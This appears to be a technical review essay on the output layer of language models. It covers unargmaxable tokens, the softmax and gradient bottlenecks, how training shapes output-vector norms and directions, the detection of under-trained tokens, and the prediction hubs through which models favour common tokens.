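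With the earlier output vectors $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (1.41, 1.41)$, token A loses by 0.41 when the hidden state is (1, 0). Reflection moves the hidden state to about (0.84, −0.54), where A wins by 0.41. One reflection is always enough when there are only two tokens. In a full vocabulary, a reflection that puts a token ahead of one rival may put another rival ahead of it. Finding a hidden state where the token wins proves that it is selectable, but it may still be selectable if the reflections don't find one, so the linear program checks the remaining tokens.

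This two-stage test found no unargmaxable tokens in GPT-2, which generates text from left to right, or in six models that fill in blanks (two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa). The quick search alone settled every token, in fewer than 1.2 steps on average.

Of 143 translation models, 13 had unargmaxable tokens, with between 1 and 184 each. All 13 came from a group of 32 Helsinki models with 512 dimensions and output biases. Most of the tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. The only two word stems were "erecti" in the Bulgarian–English model and most of the Russian word for "preliminary" in the English–Russian one. Both came from quirks in how the tokenizer splits rare spellings, and the models could write the words in other ways. For these 32 models, Grivas and colleagues left out tokens containing digits or punctuation, so the results don't show whether any tokens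 with digits are unargmaxable.

They concluded that most practitioners need not worry, and their evidence supports this for greedy generation. They did not test beam search, which keeps several partial translations at once and is more common in translation.

The number of dimensions explains part of the difference from the 2020 results. With 10,000 random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expected no unargmaxable tokens above about 30 dimensions. But the Helsinki models had some with 512 dimensions, while smaller translation models with 256 dimensions had none. Training evidently doesn't arrange the vectors randomly.

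Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) later reached the same result for language models in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*. They studied models that look up similar passages from their training text while predicting, and suspected that the lookup helped by letting the models pick unargmaxable tokens. They used Grivas and colleagues' code to test their own base model, which had a vocabulary of 33,000 tokens, and the base model from the original work on the method. Neither had any unargmaxable tokens, so they dropped this explanation.

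None of these checks covers a model as wide as Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. Individual tokens are much simpler to test, because a token is selectable if it appears even once in greedy output. Qwen3-8B answered some of Garcia's counting questions correctly in greedy generation, so at least some digits are selectable. For those digits, the hull theorem can't explain why the model failed to rank them first at the start of its answers.

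### A disputed result for GPT-2

A 2023 forum post came to a different conclusion about GPT-2. It distinguished tokens that no hidden state can select from those that are only hard to select, because they lose when the hidden state points along their own output vector but can win in another direction. In GPT-2 small, 14 printable tokens lost in their own direction, including "rawdownload" and "externalTo", which the model probably never saw in training. A linear program then classed 11 of the 14 as unselectable. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, it at first classed only 4 of 33 that way, but this calculation had left out the biases. With the biases included, all 33 appeared unselectable.

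The author has since added a notice that an important bug changes the conclusions, and that there are probably more hard-to-select tokens and fewer unselectable ones than the post claims. The post does not include the promised corrections.

The published code has at least one error, which may or may not be the bug in the notice. It requires the token's logit to exceed every logit in the vocabulary, including its own, by a small margin. No hidden state can do that, so the program should fail for every token. In the post, it switched from failure to apparent success at a margin of about one ten-millionth. Software of this kind commonly tolerates rounding errors of that size, so the switch gives no information about the token.

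The effect of the biases is also suspicious. GPT-2's biases come from the constant vector that its final LayerNorm adds to every hidden state. If hidden states can be any vector, adding a constant to all of them can't change which tokens are selectable. The reversal must therefore come from limits on the hidden state or from an error. The published code limits each coordinate to between −1 and 1, but LayerNorm routinely produces values outside that range.

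Grivas and colleagues' result for GPT-2 is more trustworthy because their search found, for every token, a specific vector that gives it the highest score, which anyone can confirm with one matrix multiplication. However, GPT-2 can produce only some of the vectors that the search considered, because LayerNorm fixes the vector's average and length before applying its learned weights and constant. GPT-2 may therefore be unable to produce any vector that selects a given token, even though the search found one.

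The "hard to select" category is also less stable than "unargmaxable". Centring the output vectors or moving LayerNorm's learned weights into the unembedding matrix can change which token scores highest along a given token's own direction. Neither step changes which vectors lie inside the hull, as long as none of the LayerNorm weights is zero.

### Distributions that the output layer cannot express

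A model may be able to rank every token first and still be unable to produce many probability distributions. This is the softmax bottleneck, which *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) stated as a limit on rank. Put the true log-probabilities in a matrix $A$, with one row per context and one column per token. A model with $d$ dimensions and no biases can only produce a matrix of logits with rank at most $d$, and softmax adds at most one to the rank of the log-probabilities. If

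$$d < \operatorname{rank}(A) - 1$$

then the model gets the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its earlier layers are.

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose output vectors roughly form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, the vectors for "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man". The logits then have equal sums too, and so

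$$p_{\text{king}} \times p_{\text{woman}} = p_{\text{queen}} \times p_{\text{man}}$$

The output vectors for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form a parallelogram with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners, so a model can't give those two words 45 percent each while giving "queen" and "man" 5 percent each. But each word can still rank first among the four, because each vector is a corner.

Four tokens can be ranked in 24 orders, but Grivas and colleagues point out that a model with two dimensions and no biases can produce only 12 of them, wherever the vectors lie (barring special alignments). The number of dimensions determines how many orders are lost, and the arrangement of the vectors determines which ones. A token is unargmaxable if the lost orders include all six that put it first. Demeter and colleagues accordingly attribute stolen probability to the arrangement of the vectors rather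 than the number of dimensions, although their results show it fading as dimensions increase.

Two dimensions are in principle enough to make every token selectable. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that a two-dimensional model can also give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision. They place the output vectors at different points on a circle, so that all have equal length. The hidden state then points in the direction of the desired token's vector, and the hidden state's length sets that token's probability.

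This is possible in principle but impractical. With 152,000 evenly spaced vectors of norm 1, the cosine between neighbors is within one billionth of 1, so the hidden state would need a norm of about 12 billion for a token's logit to exceed its neighbors' by 10.

### When a winning region is hard to learn

For a model to pick a selectable token, its earlier layers must learn to produce hidden states in that token's winning region. Grivas and colleagues suspected that this would be difficult for regions that their quick search struggled to find. The number of tokens on which the search failed varied widely with the model's random starting weights. In three otherwise identical Chinese–English models, it failed on 8, 3 and 366 tokens, although the linear program eventually showed that all of them were selectable.

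Godey and Artzi studied a more general obstacle to learning. During training, the gradient shows how each number in the model should change to reduce the error. For the logits, it is the predicted probabilities $p$ minus a vector $y$ with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. To reach the hidden state, it has to pass through the unembedding matrix $W$:

$$W^\top (p - y) = \sum_i p_i w_i - w_{\text{correct}}$$

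Training moves the hidden state toward the correct token's output vector and away from the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Backpropagation computes this update by converting the logit gradient, which has one number per token, into a gradient with one number per hidden dimension. Because there are far fewer dimensions than tokens, most of the logit gradient doesn't reach the hidden state. Godey and Artzi call this a gradient bottleneck and found that about 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's norm was lost across GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 base models.

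This loss is less severe than it sounds, because the squared lengths of the lost and remaining components add up. If the lost component has 99 percent of the gradient's norm, the remaining one still has 14 percent, and if the lost component has 95 percent, the remaining one has 31 percent. The lost component also describes changes to the logits that no change in the hidden state could make, so the gradient that reaches the hidden state is correct. The remaining question is whether training would be faster if the logits could move more freely.

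Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer layers but output layers ranging in rank from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model took 700 million tokens of text to match the final loss that the rank-32 model reached after about 11 billion. But a lower rank also restricts which distributions a model can express, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two bottlenecks.

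The artificial language SpamLang was designed to separate what a model can express from what it can learn. Each text repeats a single randomly chosen symbol, and the circle construction shows that even a two-dimensional model could express the solution. A model with 576 dimensions learned the task easily with small vocabularies, but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate tested.

The models were expressive enough, but they may have had too few training examples of each symbol. Every run used about 41 million tokens in texts of 64 tokens. Each symbol appeared in about five texts with the largest vocabulary, compared with 625 when there were 1,024 symbols. Enlarging the vocabulary thus tightened the bottleneck and also left far fewer examples per symbol.

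*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, October 2026) followed this up by adding a second output layer that picks an earlier position in the text and copies the token there. On SpamLang with 512,000 symbols, the standard model reached 34 percent accuracy, while the copying model solved the task. This doesn't settle whether the standard model failed because it had too little training on each symbol, since copying works the same way for symbols the model has rarely seen.

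Two controls in ordinary language modeling are more informative. Blocking gradients from the copying layer to the earlier layers removed most of the copying layer's benefit. The layer also didn't help models that read single bytes, which have fewer symbols (257) than dimensions. We would expect both results from a gradient bottleneck.

Neither paper tests whether tokens with small winning regions are harder to learn than equally frequent tokens with large ones. Godey and Artzi's results suggest that a model can fail to learn an output that its last layer could express. This makes Grivas and colleagues' suspicion more plausible, but the results don't show that short output vectors cause such failures.

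## What training does to output vectors

Godey and Artzi traced the training error back to the hidden state. The same error also changes the output vectors, and the formula for that change explains much of their length and direction.

### The gradient of one output vector

At each position in the training text, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, $c$:

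$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

As before, the gradient for token $i$'s logit is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The logit changes with $w_i$ at the rate $h$, and multiplying the two gives the gradient for the output vector:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

Training moves each vector against its gradient. The correct token's vector moves in the direction of the hidden state, and it moves farther if the model gave that token a low probability. Every other vector moves in the opposite direction, in proportion to the probability the model gave its token. Suppose "7" is the correct answer in the toy model, the hidden state is (1.4, 0.2), and training takes one step of size 1, which is far larger than a real training step.

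| Token | Change | New output vector | Norm | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | $+0.62\,h$ | (2.87, 2.12) | 2.83 → 3.57 | 3.20 → 4.44 |
| "8" | $-0.05\,h$ | (0.33, 2.79) | 2.83 → 2.81 | 1.12 → 1.02 |
| "The" | $-0.57\,h$ | (2.20, −3.11) | 4.24 → 3.81 | 3.60 → 2.46 |

"7" now wins. Its vector became longer and also turned toward the hidden state, so a single training step changes norm and direction together.

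The push shortened the vector for "The" because that vector had a positive cosine with the hidden state. When a vector already points away from the hidden state, a small push further away makes it longer. A token that training only ever discourages can therefore end up with a long output vector.

### Frequent, rare and unseen tokens

Over the whole training text, the pulls and pushes on token $i$'s vector balance when

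$$\sum_{\text{contexts before } i} h \;=\; \sum_{\text{all contexts}} p_i\,h$$

A frequent token gets many pulls, so its vector can settle where the two sides match. For a token that never occurs, the left side is zero. If all hidden states have a positive component along some common direction, the right side can't be zero, and the vector keeps moving away from that direction. The movement slows as $p_i$ shrinks, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step, can stop it. The final norm of an unseen token's vector therefore depends on its starting value, the length of training and the weight decay.

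Rare tokens are in between, with a few strong pulls and many weak pushes. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested which pushes make rare tokens harder to predict. They trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and classed 20 percent of its vocabulary as rare. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of 814 on rare tokens. Blocking only the pushes from contexts that precede other rare tokens lowered it to 645. Blocking the pushes from contexts that precede more common tokens lowered it to just over a tenth of that.

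They then designed a training method that weakens these pushes for rare tokens. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75 and left overall perplexity at 15.51. The model's generated text contained 345 different rare tokens, compared with 91 under ordinary training and 300 in the human reference text. These results are good evidence that the pushes can keep a model from using rare tokens, but they don't show whether the effect comes from length or direction, because the method changes both.

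### Norm is a poor guide to frequency

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots the norms of the output vectors of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, against how often each token occurs in a dataset of English text. At 20 billion tokens of training, the norm increases with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreases, so a fairly uncommon token and an extremely common one can have the same norm.

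The gradient may explain both halves of the curve, though the plot doesn't test this explanation. Rare tokens get few pulls, while a very common token, such as a comma, follows hidden states that point in many directions, so its pulls partly cancel. The plot comes from an early stage of training and one run of each model, and Lopardo and colleagues describe the pattern only by eye.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that, in some other models, frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues' finding that rare tokens have long vectors in GPT-2 small fits this pattern.

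The optimizer alone can reverse the relationship. Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) found that the average squared gradient of a token's vector is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore moves its vector about 100 times as far for the same gradient.

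Under plain gradient descent, the changes to the output vectors always sum to zero across tokens, as they do for the three tokens in the toy example, so the average output vector stays where it is. Adam amplifies the updates of rare tokens, so the changes no longer sum to zero, the average moves, and the whole set of vectors drifts away from the origin.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared Adam with Coupled Adam, a variant that uses the same step size for every token's vector. Across 13 combinations of model and dataset size, common tokens tended to have shorter vectors with Adam (correlations between norm and frequency of −0.41 to −0.66) and longer vectors with Coupled Adam (0.69 to 0.87). The largest pair of models, each with 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, predicted text almost equally well, with losses of 2.131 and 2.129, even though their correlations were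 −0.52 and 0.69.

These correlations need careful interpretation because they use raw frequencies, so a few extremely common tokens dominate them. A curve like OLMo-1B's, which falls among the most common tokens, could also produce a negative correlation. The norms were also measured without subtracting the average output vector. With Adam, that average was 40 to 82 percent as long as a typical output vector, compared with at most 14 percent for the variant. Subtracting it would change Adam's norms considerably, so part of the reversal may come from leaving the vectors uncentred.

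### When input and output share a matrix

In models that use one matrix for both input and output (weight tying), each token's vector also gets gradients from its use as an input, but the output gradients are larger. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B, about 70 percent of the gradient norm came from the output layer during the first 1,000 steps.

The vectors of a fully trained tied OLMo-1B were more similar to the output vectors of a version with separate matrices than to its input vectors. After the best linear mapping between each pair of matrices, the average cosine was 0.72 with the output vectors and 0.53 with the input vectors. The two versions had different training data, which probably lowered both figures, but GPT-Neo and Pythia gave the same ordering.

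To test whether the balance of gradients was the cause, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradients by five in a new training run. This made the tied matrix slightly more like an input matrix (from 0.216 to 0.222) and slightly less like an output matrix (from 0.384 to 0.369). Both shifts are in the expected direction but very small for a fivefold change, so the balance of gradients probably isn't the whole explanation.

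Findings about output vectors should therefore carry over fairly well to tied models, which use one matrix for both input and output vectors. Experiments that edit output vectors are cleaner, though, in models with separate matrices, such as Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or fewer are tied.

### Frequency stored as a direction

A model can also make a token common by pointing its output vector in a suitable direction. In a model without biases, average the logarithm of the token's probability over many contexts:

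$$\overline{\log p_i} = w_i \cdot \bar h - \overline{\log Z}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state and $Z$ is the sum in the softmax denominator. The last term is the same for every token, so differences between tokens' average log-probabilities depend only on the dot products of their vectors with $\bar h$. For example, the output vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) both have norm 1. If the average hidden state is (5, 0), their average log-probabilities differ by 6, so the first token is typically about 400 times as probable as the second. Adding the same vector to every output vector can change the norms but not this difference, so the difference is a better measure of frequency bias than the norm.

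*Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to derive an approximate rule for a token's average probability. The derivation replaces the average of the logarithms with the logarithm of the average, which works if the token's probability doesn't vary too much. The approximation fails for a token that is almost certain in a few contexts and almost impossible elsewhere. If a token has a probability of 0.99 in one context out of 1,000 and one in a billion in the rest, its average probability is about 0.001, but its average log-probability corresponds to a probability of about one in a billion.

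The rule nevertheless fit real models well. Cho and colleagues used linear regression to predict the logarithm of each token's average probability from the coordinates of its output vector. The regression explained between 83 and 99.8 percent of the variance in eight models, and 86 to 89 percent in the four of them that generate text from left to right. Only a few of the main directions in which the output vectors vary correlated strongly with probability. However, the regression could pick any direction, so its good fit doesn't establish that the direction it picked is that of the average hidden state.

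They then edited the vectors along the direction they had found to make chosen tokens up to 20 times more or less likely. In GPT-2 small, the resulting probability was typically within about 20 percent of the target on the texts used to find the direction. In GPT-2 XL, it was off by a factor of nearly two. Moving the vectors in a random direction did worse than leaving them alone. The edits cover only ten randomly chosen tokens per model, but they show that this direction controls how often a token is predicted and doesn't just correlate with it.

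Cho and colleagues also examined checkpoints of the Pythia models and found that the output vectors reflected token frequencies very early in training, before most of the weights had moved far toward their final values. The gradient makes this unsurprising. Suppose that at the start of training all $V$ tokens have probability $1/V$ and the hidden states are all close to $\bar h$. The average update for a token with frequency $f$ is then proportional to

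$$\left(f - \frac{1}{V}\right)\bar h$$

The output vectors of tokens with frequency above $1/V$ move toward the average hidden state, and those of rarer tokens move away from it. As a result, a single direction encodes token frequency before the model learns to tell contexts apart.

Two papers from 2026 find similar directions using other methods. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* removed the parts of the hidden state that lie along certain directions of the unembedding matrix. This changed the logits of frequent tokens much more than those of rare or randomly chosen tokens.

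*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) took the average internal state of a one-layer model and scored tokens with it as though it were a hidden state. The top tokens were the comma and words such as "and", "the" and "in". A learned bias for each token could have stored token frequencies instead, but adding one shortened the average state by only 6 percent. The model's architecture differs considerably from a transformer's, so the result is suggestive at best.

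### Tokens that training hardly touches

Developers usually build the vocabulary before training the model, often from different text, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these under-trained tokens. In the code model StarCoder2, several of them came from a single document that demonstrated the longest possible variable names in Java. Others are short pieces left over after the tokenizer merges them into longer ones. For example, " includ" in the Qwen tokenizers becomes rare once " include" and " including" have their own tokens (*LiteToken*, 2026).

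If a token is never correct, training never pulls its output vector toward a hidden state. The same hidden states push the vectors of all such tokens away, so these vectors drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that this is useful to the model, because one constant component in the hidden state can then keep the logits of all these tokens very low.

Their detector for tied models uses this shared direction:

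1. It averages the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders.
2. It computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between that average and every output vector.
3. It takes the closest 2 percent of the vocabulary as candidates.
4. It prompts the model to repeat each candidate, and confirms those whose probability stays below 1 percent for every prompt.

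For models with separate input and output matrices, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the norm of the input vector instead. An unused token's input vector gets no gradient, so it stays at its small starting value or decays toward zero.

In most models, the prompts confirmed between 5 and 50 percent of the candidates, or about 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. The extremes were 6 of 1,280 candidates in Jamba and 2,450 of 2,966 in Qwen1.5 32B. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7 7B and confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens. Testing only the 993 top candidates confirmed 175. For this model, the ranking therefore found most of the failures, but more than four in five of its candidates passed the test.

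Later papers applied the method to other models. *From Where Words Come* (2026) used it on three code models. The under-trained tokens were mostly non-Latin words and characters in CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, but mostly code-related strings in StarCoder2. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers by training a model of about a billion parameters with each, using dummy tokens that never occurred in training as a reference. The tokenizer that allowed some multi-word tokens produced far fewer under-trained tokens.

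Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a much broader definition in *GlitchPatch*. They asked models to repeat every token in the vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one of these tasks for 17 percent of tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B did so for 12 percent. Most of these tokens are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense, since a model can miscount the letters of a common word.

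Splitting these tokens into smaller ones in the input, without changing the model, fixed 85 percent of the failing tokens on average across ten models. The output vectors stayed the same, so they can't have made correct answers impossible. This doesn't show that the models could output the original tokens, because spelling and counting don't require outputting them, and a model can write the same string using smaller tokens.

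Single digits occur constantly in ordinary text, so under-training is not a plausible explanation for Garcia's counting failures.

### What the weights alone can show

From the unembedding matrix alone, we can tell whether some vector could select a token and whether the token's output vector resembles those of unused tokens, but not which hidden states the model produces. An unusual output vector is therefore a reason to test a token, though the test may well find nothing wrong. For example, "SolidGoldMagikarp" has one of the longest output vectors in GPT-2 small, but Land and Bartolo's prompts didn't confirm it as a failure in the two larger GPT-2 models they tested.

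A low probability also doesn't prove that a token was absent from training. Jamba's start-of-text marker appears in its training data, and its weights clearly reflect that. But the model gave the marker a probability of at most about one in 100 million, even when prompted to repeat it. Such a marker occurs as an input but is never the correct next token.

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) broke the unembedding matrix into its main directions and listed the tokens that score highest on each. In Gemma-2-2B, the list for the strongest direction consisted largely of words spelled with the long s (ſ) of old printed books, and the vectors of the top 20 tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with each other. Miyashita concluded that the training data contained a large amount of historical text.

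Land and Bartolo's results suggest nearly the opposite. They found many tokens with the long s among the under-trained ones in earlier Gemma models, and under-trained tokens are expected to have very similar vectors. The sign of such a direction is also arbitrary, so the tokens at the top of the list may be ones the model's actual hidden states suppress. The matrix alone isn't enough to determine which reading is right.

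Miyashita's second method scores each token by how strongly its output vector extends along all of these directions, and flags the tokens with the lowest scores. It flagged 2 to 5 percent of the vocabulary in three models, including a known glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B. Miyashita notes that some of these tokens may simply be rare, and did not measure how many of them malfunction.

Explaining a particular failure also requires the hidden state at the position where it happened, because the margin between the expected token and the token the model chose depends on that state.

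## Which tokens models favour when they predict real text

Running a model on real text gives us its hidden states, which we can't get from the weights alone. We can then count how often the model ranks each token near the top.

### Prediction hubs

In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) counted how often each token appears among a model's ten most probable next tokens. They tested five models of 6.7 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral). They gave each model 50,000 short contexts from each of three corpora: BookCorpus, WikiText-103 and Pile10k, a small sample of Pythia's training data. They called a token a hub if it was in the top ten for at least 100 of the 50,000 contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token is in the top ten for ten contexts on average.

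Every model had about 500 hubs on every corpus, which is about 1 percent of the vocabulary in Pythia's case. The published counts imply that these hubs filled between 65 and 83 percent of the places in the lists. The top hubs were common tokens such as the line break, the comma, "the" and "and". Hubs that appeared more often in the lists also tended to be more frequent in the same corpus, with a rank correlation between 0.63 and 0.79.

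Even a perfect predictor would have hubs, because a token can be the most likely choice far more often than it occurs. Suppose the next token in some context is "the" 30 percent of the time and each of 70 nouns 1 percent of the time. A perfect predictor would always rank "the" first in that context, although "the" occurs there only 30 percent of the time.

The accuracy figures fit this benign reading. Pythia's first choice on Pile10k was right 39 percent of the time when it was a hub and 28 percent of the time when it wasn't a hub. Since its overall accuracy was 37 percent, roughly four in five of its first choices must have been hubs. Hub predictions were more accurate for all five models on all three corpora, by 5 to 11 percentage points. However, the two groups of predictions come from different contexts, and places where a comma or "the" belongs may be easier to predict. So although the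 gap is good evidence that hubs aren't mostly mistakes, it doesn't measure how much favouring common tokens helps.

The favored tokens also depend on the text. On Pile10k, how often Pythia's hubs appeared had a correlation of 0.71 with token frequencies in Pile10k but only 0.25 with those in BookCorpus. Part of that drop occurs because BookCorpus is all in lower case, so any capitalized hub has a frequency of zero there. A fairer comparison uses BookCorpus contexts and the model's whole training data. On those contexts, the correlation for Pythia was 0.72 with BookCorpus frequencies and 0.66 with training frequencies. For OLMo, the figures were 0.70 and 0.61. The model seems to adjust to the text, but only modestly. This adjustment must come from the hidden states, because the output vectors are the same for every corpus.

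Pythia already had hubs after 512 of its 143,000 training steps, but their correlation with frequency on BookCorpus was only 0.39 at that point and reached 0.72 by the end. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that common tokens also dominate the guesses read from a trained model's early layers. The researchers read these guesses with the tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. Training the correction on ordinary text could itself have produced the pattern, so they trained a lens with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most frequent token. That token still appeared overwhelmingly often among the top guesses.

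Nielsen and colleagues only observed the models, and they acknowledge that they have no causal explanation for hubs. Their counts are consistent with either a constant push toward common tokens or thousands of separate, correct predictions that a comma was likely.

An intervention in a smaller model suggests that the preference for common tokens may be too strong. Stolfo and colleagues set individual last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M to their average values and found some that move the model's output toward or away from the corpus frequencies. One neuron moves it closer, apparently by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. They infer that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. But the neuron's effect depends on the contexts in which it is active, and common tokens may be more likely in those contexts.

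### A constant push toward common words

GPT-2's preference comes partly from the constant vector $b$ in its final LayerNorm, which adds $w_i \cdot b$ to the logit of token $i$ in every context.

In the toy model, suppose that the hidden state (1.4, 0.2) is the sum of (1.3, 0.3), which depends on the text, and a constant vector (0.1, −0.1). The constant vector adds 0.6 to the logit of "The", subtracts 0.24 from that of "8" and leaves that of "7" unchanged. Without it, the logits are 3.0 for "The", 3.2 for "7" and 1.36 for "8", so "7" wins. The output vector for "7" is at right angles to the constant vector, so the constant vector would add nothing to the logit of "7" even if that output vector were longer or shorter.

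When Kobayashi and colleagues removed this vector, they measured both perplexity on ordinary text and the divergence from word frequencies. The last column of the table is the rank correlation between $w_i \cdot b$ and word frequency.

| Model | Divergence, with → without | Perplexity, with → without | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 → 0.83 | 19.4 → 65.9 | 0.78 |
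| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 → 0.34 | 14.6 → 21.3 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 → 0.17 | 12.7 → 13.6 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 → 0.17 | 11.4 → 12.1 | 0.70 |

Changing only one component gives much stronger evidence about cause than a correlation does. The vector pushes predictions toward common words in all four models, and GPT-2 small relies on it heavily. A model trained without such a vector might do just as well, since the rest of the network would learn to compensate.

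The last column shows why the experiment was necessary. In GPT-2 XL, the vector orders words by frequency almost as well as in GPT-2 small, yet removing it has little effect. The rank correlation cannot reveal this because it measures only the order of the pushes, not their size. The largest model must get most of its preference for common words from elsewhere, presumably from the part of the hidden state that varies with the text.

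Further training or weakening $b$ can change this preference. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation between $w_i \cdot b$ and word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. When they reduced $b$ to 70 percent strength in GPT-2 XL, without any training, the model wrote slightly more varied text, and its score for resemblance to human writing rose from 0.90 to 0.92. This gain appeared only when sampling was limited to likely tokens. When the model could sample any token, halving $b$ lowered the resemblance score from 0.82 to 0.61.

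Models with RMSNorm have no such vector, but any component that stays nearly constant across hidden states can have the same effect. Such a component could lie along the shared probability direction that Cho and colleagues found. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, the ranking of tokens by the model's average state correlated at 0.46 with their training frequency.

### Small differences that decide close contests

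A general preference for common tokens helps explain which tokens become candidates, but it does little to explain which one the model picks when two are plausible, such as "cup" and "glass" in Xu's sentence about pouring milk.

Xu measured changes to the hidden state in two ways. The logit distance, $D$, is the sum of the squared changes in all the logits, after subtracting their average change. The prediction change, $K$, is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. If $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$ and $V$ is the number of tokens, both are sums over pairs of tokens (the second only approximately, for small changes):

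$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i<j} (\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j)^2 \qquad\qquad K \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j)^2$$

The logit distance weights every pair of tokens equally. Qwen3-8B has more than 11 billion pairs, and in any context nearly all of them consist of tokens with almost no chance of coming next. The prediction change weights each pair by the probabilities of both tokens, so only pairs of plausible tokens contribute much.

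Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.1 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.1 changes their probabilities to 55 and 45 percent. The logit distance is 0.02 and the prediction change is 0.005. Making the same changes to two tokens that each have a probability of one in a million gives the same logit distance, but a prediction change 500,000 times smaller.

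The same problem affects statistics about the output vectors. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds perpendicular directions for the hidden state. Each direction's singular value is how far the logits move when the hidden state moves one unit along it. If the matrix is centred, the squared singular value is also the sum, over all tokens, of the squared component of each output vector along that direction. A direction therefore has a small singular value when the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies along it, even if two tokens differ only along that direction.

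Suppose "cup" has the output vector (5, 0.5), "glass" has (5, −0.5), and 100,000 other vectors spread widely along the first coordinate, with zero in the second. The second direction has a tiny singular value compared with the first, but it still decides which of the two tokens scores higher. The hidden state (1, 1) gives "cup" a score of 5.5 and "glass" a score of 4.5, and (1, −1) reverses the scores. Both vectors have a norm of 5.02, so comparing their norms can't predict which token wins.

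The ten models that Xu tested (seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models) resemble this example. For each of 1,024 web texts, Xu took the part of the final hidden state that lies along the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with its average over other texts. These replacements moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but they changed the most probable token in 25 to 48 percent of the texts, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes.

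The effect behind these averages varied widely between texts. The smallest directions gave the larger prediction change in only 47 to 68 percent of texts, and the median text showed almost no extra loss. In most models, the worst-affected tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. The effects tended to be worst where the output vectors of the two leading tokens differed unusually strongly along these directions, as the explanation predicts. Raising the temperature provided another check, because it spreads probability over more tokens and so makes the contest between the two leading ones matter less. At a temperature of 8, the smallest directions changed predictions less than random ones did.

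The directions with the smallest singular values matter out of proportion to how far they move the logits. This affects compression in practice, since dropping the 20 percent of directions with the smallest singular values from the matrix increased the loss more than dropping the same number of random ones. They are still not the most important directions overall. In nine of the ten models, removing the information in the 5 percent of directions with the largest singular values increased the loss at least as much as removing the information in the smallest ones.

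Most of the effect seems to come from the kinds of tokens that models often predict. Xu drew pairs of tokens in proportion to their average predicted probability, ignoring context. The share of these pairs' difference that lay in the smallest directions was 7 to 11 times the share for pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For the two most likely tokens in a particular text, the share was only 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the pairs drawn by average probability.

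*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* reports a compatible pattern in three other models. Removing the directions with the largest or smallest singular values changed the logits of frequent tokens the most, at least for an artificial hidden state built from corpus word frequencies. Common tokens therefore appear to differ from one another along directions that have little effect on statistics over the whole vocabulary.

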